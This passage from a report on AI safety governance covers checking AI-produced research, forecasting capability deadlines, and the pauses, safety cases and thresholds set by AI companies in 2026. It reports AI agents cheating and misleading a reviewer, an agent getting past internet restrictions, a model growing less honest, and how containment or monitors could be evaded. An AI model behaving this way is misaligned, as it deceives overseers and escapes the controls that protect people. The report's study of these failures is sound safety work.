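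The main reply to this circularity objection is that people can check the work without trusting whoever did it. For example, a proof's validity does not depend on who wrote it. Chen and colleagues applied this idea by keeping one benchmark out of the agents' reach and having a monitor read their code. They caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer about what they were doing. None of the methods the study reported came from a cheating attempt.

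The monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, which weakened the checks. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The 39 cases are therefore a minimum, and an agent that tried harder to hide its cheating might not have been caught.

How far the reply succeeds depends on what people ask the AI to do:

| Task for the AI researcher | How people can check the result |
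|---|---|
| Reduce a fault that people can measure | Use tests that the AI has never seen |
| Find a hidden aim that people have planted | Compare the answer with the planted aim |
| Show that a model has a particular hidden aim | Predict what the model will do in new trials, and run them |
| Show that a model has no hidden aim | Only indirectly, from how often similar searches find planted aims |
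| Combine many findings into one estimate of risk | Only indirectly, from past estimates of other systems |

AI can help a great deal with the search for hidden aims. Even an untrustworthy AI might produce a useful lead, because people can test its claim that a model has a hidden aim. A finding that the model has no hidden aims is harder to check, and a company that wants to release the model is hoping for that finding.

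Bowkis and colleagues argue that the last kind of task is a problem even if every AI researcher is honest. They call such tasks "fuzzy" and hard to supervise because they have no clear standard of success and people judge them in systematically flawed ways. Training an AI on people's approval then teaches it to make the mistakes that people miss. The AI may also make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the purpose of a test to the model taking it.

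Several sound studies can also lead to a bad conclusion when combined. Suppose a company starts with a 10% estimate that a model is scheming, and ten studies all find nothing. A scheming model would have had a 50% chance of passing each one. If the studies are independent, the estimate falls to about 0.01%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten depend on the same false assumption and would have found nothing even if the model were scheming. The estimate then falls only to about 1.1%, a hundred times higher. If the company's threshold for publishing the model's weights was 0.1%, it would publish them based on the first calculation but not the second.

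Human research has the same problem, but AI could make it worse. Copies of one model share their training and probably many of their blind spots, and they can produce studies faster than people can read them. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the mistake, but in this field a company might already have released a dangerous system by then.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to get better judgement from AI systems that do research. Developers could train them on related tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over, or break a hard question into parts that people can judge more easily. They think neither method works well enough yet. People can't easily tell whether a skill has carried over to a task that nobody can mark, and current methods for dividing up a question don't handle shared assumptions.

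Developers could at least measure how good an AI's judgement is. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving it research problems that people solved after its training data ended, so the answers are known but the AI hasn't seen them. They also propose having non-experts supervise the AI on questions whose answers experts can check. An AI that did well on many such problems would deserve more trust, though a scheming AI could do well in order to gain that trust.

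A company can use an AI to do research now, even if it knows little about the AI's goals, as long as people can check the results and the AI can't tamper with the checks. The company needs to know much more before it lets the AI decide which evidence matters or whether a successor is safe, and it can't put off learning this until the AI can help.

### Whether reliable products are enough

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that society needs to understand how AI systems work inside before it can use them safely. They reject both utopian and dystopian visions of AI because these treat it as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025), and they compare AI to electricity. A household can rely on its wiring without knowing any physics, because electricians follow rules that work and a fuse cuts the power when something goes wrong.

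*AI as Normal Technology* separates a model from the products that companies build with it. Narayanan's slides for the paper trace a path from new methods to products, then to early adoption, and then to the adaptation of people and institutions. For instance, a company builds a code editor with a language model, and individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Narayanan stresses that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. On this view, the most important facts come from use, and slow adoption gives people time to collect them.

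The comparison holds for products whose failures are frequent, visible and easy to undo. If an AI code editor introduces bugs, programmers will notice, complain and switch to another one. Its maker can improve it without knowing whether it has a goal in any structural sense. For such a product, a year of records of ordinary customers using it may be better evidence than any study of its activations.

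The comparison with wiring fails when a model can recognise a test or look for a way round its safeguards, because wiring does neither. A good record is still evidence about such a model, but only for situations where it had nothing to gain from behaving differently.

Slow adoption doesn't always protect people either. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from claiming that AI's effects arrive gradually to claiming that AI is like earlier technologies. Effects may be gradual only at first. The attack on Hugging Face is a better counterexample than any forecast, because it harmed another company before anybody had adopted a product.

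A record of reliable use can be a reason to sell the code editor more widely, but not to give a new research model tools and network access, because nobody has used that model yet.

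## Setting deadlines and deciding when facts are missing

A company can put off learning a fact about a system only if it will still have time to learn it before a decision depends on it. To check this, the company can pick a decision that would be hard to reverse, estimate when it will have to make it, and subtract the time it needs to find the fact, check it and act on it:

$$t_{\text{start}}=t_{\text{decision}}-(t_{\text{find}}+t_{\text{check}}+t_{\text{act}}).$$

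Suppose a company expects to decide in May 2027 whether a model may work on its successor's code for a month with nobody reviewing the work. The effects would be hard to undo, because people might not find everything the model had put into the successor. The company wants to know how often its audits would catch a hidden aim in this model. It needs four months to plant aims in copies of the model and search for them, two months for an outside team to repeat the search, and one month to retrain the model or tighten its limits if the results are bad. It therefore has to start in October 2026.

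A company partly chooses its own deadline, because it doesn't have to let a model work alone as soon as the model can. But from then on, waiting risks letting a competitor get ahead. The company can therefore use a forecast of capabilities to estimate when the pressure to decide will begin.

### From 16 hours to a working month

The most useful measure for this example is METR's 50% time horizon, the task length, in expert working time, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated it by timing experts on a large set of tasks and testing how often AI models completed the same ones. The horizon was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and for the best models it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

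METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at 16 hours or more. A working month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings still to come was

$$\log_2\frac{167}{16}\approx 3.4.$$

How long this takes depends on which past rate continues. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a possible doubling time of four months in 2024. The 3.4 doublings would take about 10 months at the fastest rate, 13.5 months at the middle one and 22 months at the slowest.

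The starting point is just as uncertain. METR's interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, which leaves between 4.3 and 1.6 doublings. Counting from the middle of March 2026, the best models would reach a working month on these dates:

| Horizon in March 2026 | Doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | April 2027 | August 2027 | July 2028 |
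| 16 hours | January 2027 | May 2027 | January 2028 |
| 55 hours | August 2026 | September 2026 | January 2027 |

The dates span almost two years, and two of them have already passed. Nobody can easily check whether a model reached the threshold on either date, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The longest task in METR's original set took people 16 hours, so an estimate of 55 hours refers to tasks much longer than any in that set.

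The company in the example has seven months of work to do before the decision. It should have started in June 2026 if the fastest rate from 16 hours holds, but could wait until June 2027 if the slowest rate holds.

The rate may also be changing. In 2026, METR's researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, they estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the speed-up. This estimate isn't a doubling time for the horizon, but if the same speed-up cut the doubling time from four months to two, the 13.5 months would shrink to less than seven.

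A 50% success rate may also be the wrong standard. A company wouldn't leave a model alone for a month if the model failed at half of its projects. If the company wanted an 80% success rate, and the model's 80% horizon were a fifth as long as its 50% horizon, the horizon would have to double another 2.3 times. At four months per doubling, this would move the date from May 2027 to February 2028.

### Human-level capability has no single date

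A model with a horizon of one working month might still lack human-level capability, because METR measures mostly software and research tasks. If its horizon for ordinary office work were a tenth as long, that horizon would lag by 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the middle rate.

People who forecast human-level capability directly give a much wider range of dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports that the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of prediction) in 2047. Its demanding definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the median panellist considered 80% likely, so the experts' answers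 imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, is the main source for a far earlier date. The Federation of American Scientists' memo cites a 2025 forecast by him and his colleagues for its claim that systems with human-level general capabilities could arrive "as early as 2027".

The two dates are 23 years apart partly because the memo gives the early end of a range and the institute gives a median. The institute's test is also strict. An AI that outdid nearly every lawyer, programmer and accountant but was a mediocre therapist would fail it, though it would count as human-level for many purposes. Some of the gap is real disagreement about the pace of progress, and the institute has said that its median expert is probably underestimating recent progress substantially.

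A company that used either date without asking what it measured could plan badly. It could plan badly with a median, too. Suppose that each month of being unprepared costs $c_{\text{late}}$ and each month of being ready too soon costs $c_{\text{early}}$. The average cost is lowest if the company prepares for the date $t$ at which

$$P(\text{decision falls due before } t)=\frac{c_{\text{early}}}{c_{\text{early}}+c_{\text{late}}}.$$

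If being late is nine times as bad as being early, the company should set its deadline so that it thinks there is a 10% chance the decision will arrive before then. Two people with the same median estimate of when the decision will arrive may therefore choose very different deadlines, if one thinks an early arrival is much more likely than the other does.

### A decision that came before human level

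OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has two upper levels for hacking, High and Critical. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this view the night before, based on evaluations from the previous few days.

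OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) settled the matter on 1 September. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target, given only the goal. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks, but OpenAI worried that it might have seen the answers in training and built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. In that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

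The rise from High to Critical took about seven months, and the final step, from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding, took 25 days. A company that began studying a model's respect for limits on the day of the first warning would have had only those 25 days. In the earlier example, finding, checking and acting on one fact took seven months. OpenAI would have had enough time for such a programme only if it had started when it released the first High model, and it couldn't have run the programme on Astra itself.

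The decision also came before release. *Path to Astra* treats unauthorised actions by the model as a danger during development as well as after it, and OpenAI had to change Astra's training while it was under way. A deadline of "before human-level capability" would not have helped, because Astra needed only to be very good at hacking.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped work on its models several times in 2026, and a different fact was missing each time.

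In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model that could work on one problem for a long time. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that none of the existing tests had covered. The missing fact was how the model would behave over long runs, and OpenAI learned it by letting people use the model. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began to monitor whole runs instead of single actions, gave users more control, and then restored limited access. The new tests covered the failures that people had noticed, and OpenAI used them in place of general knowledge of how the model behaves.

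In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as quoted by Help Net Security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the attack, the early evidence about Astra and fast progress in OpenAI's own research as reasons for urgency.

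OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. *Path to Astra* links the restart to new safety and security requirements for the training environment, including isolation, network controls and monitoring. It gives no figure for how much evidence of alignment would have been enough. OpenAI's smaller runs in the meantime may well have provided some evidence, but the publicly stated condition had changed from what the model would try to do to limits on what it could do in the training environment. Those limits are a reasonable substitute during training if they work.

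In September, an agent slipped through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The company did not know whether its safeguards still let a model reach the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes what replaced those restrictions. The company now trains frontier models with no live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

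OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models whose training it had paused. Its tests showed that the model had become less honest and less careful about permission, and it could withhold the model without knowing what had caused the change. Bad results can be enough to justify withholding a model, but releasing one because of good results is justified only if the tests would have caught a problem.

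OpenAI also lost little by waiting, only a product cycle. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi points out that GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so customers already had a strong model. OpenAI hoped to train further models from the same base, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. The delay did not solve the problem of incomplete reporting, which GPT-6.2 Astra still had when it came out.

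Anthropic had moved in the other direction in February, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Missing knowledge was enough reason to stop under the old pledge, but under the new policy a company with a rival close behind could decide to continue without learning anything about its own model.

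Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, though its chief executive, Amodei, said that no particular incident had prompted this. He announced the delay in an essay, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company wanted to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, it moved more than 100 extra employees to safety and security work and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

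Six weeks is about half the doubling time at METR's fastest rate. Security engineers can fix many faults in that time, but nobody could carry out the seven-month audit programme. The missing fact is whether a model that doesn't exist yet will be aligned. In its place, Anthropic will use its own judgement in January of whether it has made enough progress. Amodei says he will extend the delay if it hasn't.

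Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI likewise says its September pause set it back against competitors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors at least didn't treat the delay as a disaster, though a one-day rise can have many causes.

### Bringing in outsiders

When a company judges its own progress, outsiders also don't know whether its account is accurate. In a September essay, Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, and Altman supported the essay.

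In its review of Anthropic, METR used such access to learn that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-specified tasks. Outsiders could not have worked this out from public releases, and the deadline calculation depends on numbers like it. But access doesn't guarantee an answer about motives. METR's investigators worked inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and still couldn't run the main model involved.

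Existing law applies to only some of these decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act, covers models the company has released. It covers models in internal use only in some cases, where the danger is that a model evades oversight. The decision to start or continue a training run comes before both release and internal use.

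Amodei wants the law to apply earlier, requiring a company to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and the authorities could block its release. He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve later ones. Anthropic has begun voluntarily waiting 14 days.

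A fourteen-day waiting period is long enough to run existing tests and read the results. Ninety days might be enough to measure how often a known audit finds planted aims, if the auditors had everything ready, but it would leave little time for others to check the answer. In those ninety days, the best models' time horizon would double at METR's fastest rate.

Someone would also have to do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines one developer's blueprint for regulation, which assumes a new industry of private assessors. The institute suggests that a government body might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies to assess. It thinks the hardest part is liability for severe harm, which would attach consequences to the other duties but which the blueprint includes only as a principle,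 without a workable standard.

A legal duty to audit moves the judgement of a model from people who want to release it to people who have less to gain from its release, but it can't give them a method that nobody has. If the best available audit finds 58% of hidden aims, as the best tool did in AuditBench, a compulsory audit would still miss the other 42%.

### Safety cases before training continues

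*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. On 28 September 2026, a week after the agent had reached the chatbot, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied this idea to training. It proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee, which makes the safety argument less rigorous than one for an aircraft or a reactor.

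For the technical part of the argument, the developer has to show that training doesn't reward bad habits, that the environment would contain a model that had them, and that monitors would catch what containment missed. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the measures. Developers would clean up the training tasks so that cheating isn't rewarded, track how often the model recognises tests, and block the run if that rate reached a set level. They would also hide the model's written reasoning from the automatic graders, so that training doesn't teach it to disguise that reasoning, and keep records that no agent can alter.

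The operating rules are surprisingly strict for a company's own guidelines. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 in the Chinese financial press, reports that a colleague must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the case and estimates the risk separately, and the training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If nobody answers a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The company must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, undermines the case.

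The developer doesn't know which goals the model is acquiring, and relies on the three layers instead. If containment and monitoring work, the run may be acceptable even with a bad goal. How reassuring this is depends on whether the layers fail independently. A model that becomes better at hacking may become better at both escaping the environment and disabling the monitor, so the developer can't calculate the overall risk by multiplying three small chances of failure. OpenAI also uses its monitors to catch known kinds of misbehaviour, but its tests had not covered the kind of failure that occurred in July.

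OpenAI's guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and exclude deployment. Such limits are normal. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that a safety case covers only a given context. If a model is safe in a sealed cluster because it can't reach the internet, that is little evidence of how it will act on a customer's laptop. By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before release. It relies more on isolation in the first stage and more on the model's alignment in the later ones, so the evidence about the model's goals has to become stronger as its access grows.

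### Thresholds in place of dates

A shared rule could tie the deadline to a level of capability, so that no one would need to forecast when models will reach it. OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) traces the idea to an essay by Pachocki from eight days earlier.

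OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at position $i$, its perplexity over $N$ tokens is

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\Big).$$

A lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were picking at random from eight candidates each time.

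Perplexity takes little compute to measure and falls fairly smoothly as models improve, which makes it attractive for setting thresholds in advance. Pachocki accepts that values from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published. The failure to capture reasoning gains matters most for control. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks or at hacking without making it much better at predicting text, so a model could stay below the threshold while becoming the kind of system the threshold was meant to catch. The other evaluations would have to detect such models.

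OpenAI wants monitorability to be the test for the first threshold, because its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Unlike earlier commitments to "adequate safeguards", this test would make a fact about how a system works a condition for building a stronger one. Developers can already measure monitorability, at least for known kinds of misbehaviour. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, and it might take on some of this.

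### When the deadline has passed

If a decision falls due and the fact is still missing, a company can wait, limit the system's powers, or proceed and watch. The threshold rule from earlier in the report can compare them. Take the same stakes as before, a benefit of 1 if the system is safe and a loss of 14 if it isn't, and suppose that:

- waiting costs 0.05;
- limits on the system keep 60% of the benefit and cut the loss from 14 to 3;
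- monitoring keeps 90% of the benefit, because it sometimes interrupts honest work, and prevents 70% of the loss.

| Option | Value if the chance of danger is 10% | Value if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed with no precautions | −0.50 | −2.00 |
| Wait | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Limit the system's powers | 0.24 | −0.12 |
| Proceed and watch | 0.39 | −0.12 |

Watching is best if the chance of danger is 10%, but the company should wait if it is 20%. The ranking also depends heavily on how well the monitor works. If the monitor prevented only half of the loss, watching would be worth 0.11 at a 10% chance of danger, and limits would be better.

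The calculation leaves out what the company could learn while it waits. Waiting two months may be worthwhile if an audit will finish in six weeks. If nobody is looking for the missing fact, or if finding it takes years, the company will face the same decision after the wait, with stronger competitors. By Amodei's estimate, a reliable scan of models will take five to ten years, so no pause that companies took in 2026 was long enough to wait for one. A company can usefully wait for a smaller fact, such as whether a particular gap in the network is closed.

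Limits provide more time than a short pause because people can keep using the system. A model without internet access can still write code, and a company can still study it. But limits prevent the model from doing some work, and they may fail without warning, as OpenAI's did in September. They also need to be tested again for every stronger model. Containment's success against GPT-5.6 Sol is weak evidence that it will hold against Astra, which is better at hacking.

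OpenAI released Astra with both access limits and monitoring. At first, only a small group of testers got its advanced hacking abilities. For everyone else, classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's API stops.

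Monitoring helps only with harm that somebody can stop partway or undo. An alert that arrives after a model has copied its weights to an outside server is useful mainly to investigators. The monitors also rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself concluded it needs audits that don't depend only on a model's chain of thought. *Path to Astra* acknowledges that monitoring can't replace good alignment as capabilities grow. In the table's terms, the share of the loss that a monitor prevents may fall from one model to the next, and a company that last measured it on an older model would not notice.

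People find it hard to choose calmly among these options on the day a decision is due, when the model is ready and a competitor has just released one. A company can choose beforehand by writing down what it will do if the fact is still missing on a given date. OpenAI's rule for unanswered alerts already works this way for a single run, which pauses unless somebody acts. The company that expected to decide in May 2027 whether its model could work alone for a month could similarly require people to keep reviewing the model's code until an outside team has confirmed how often the audit finds planted aims.
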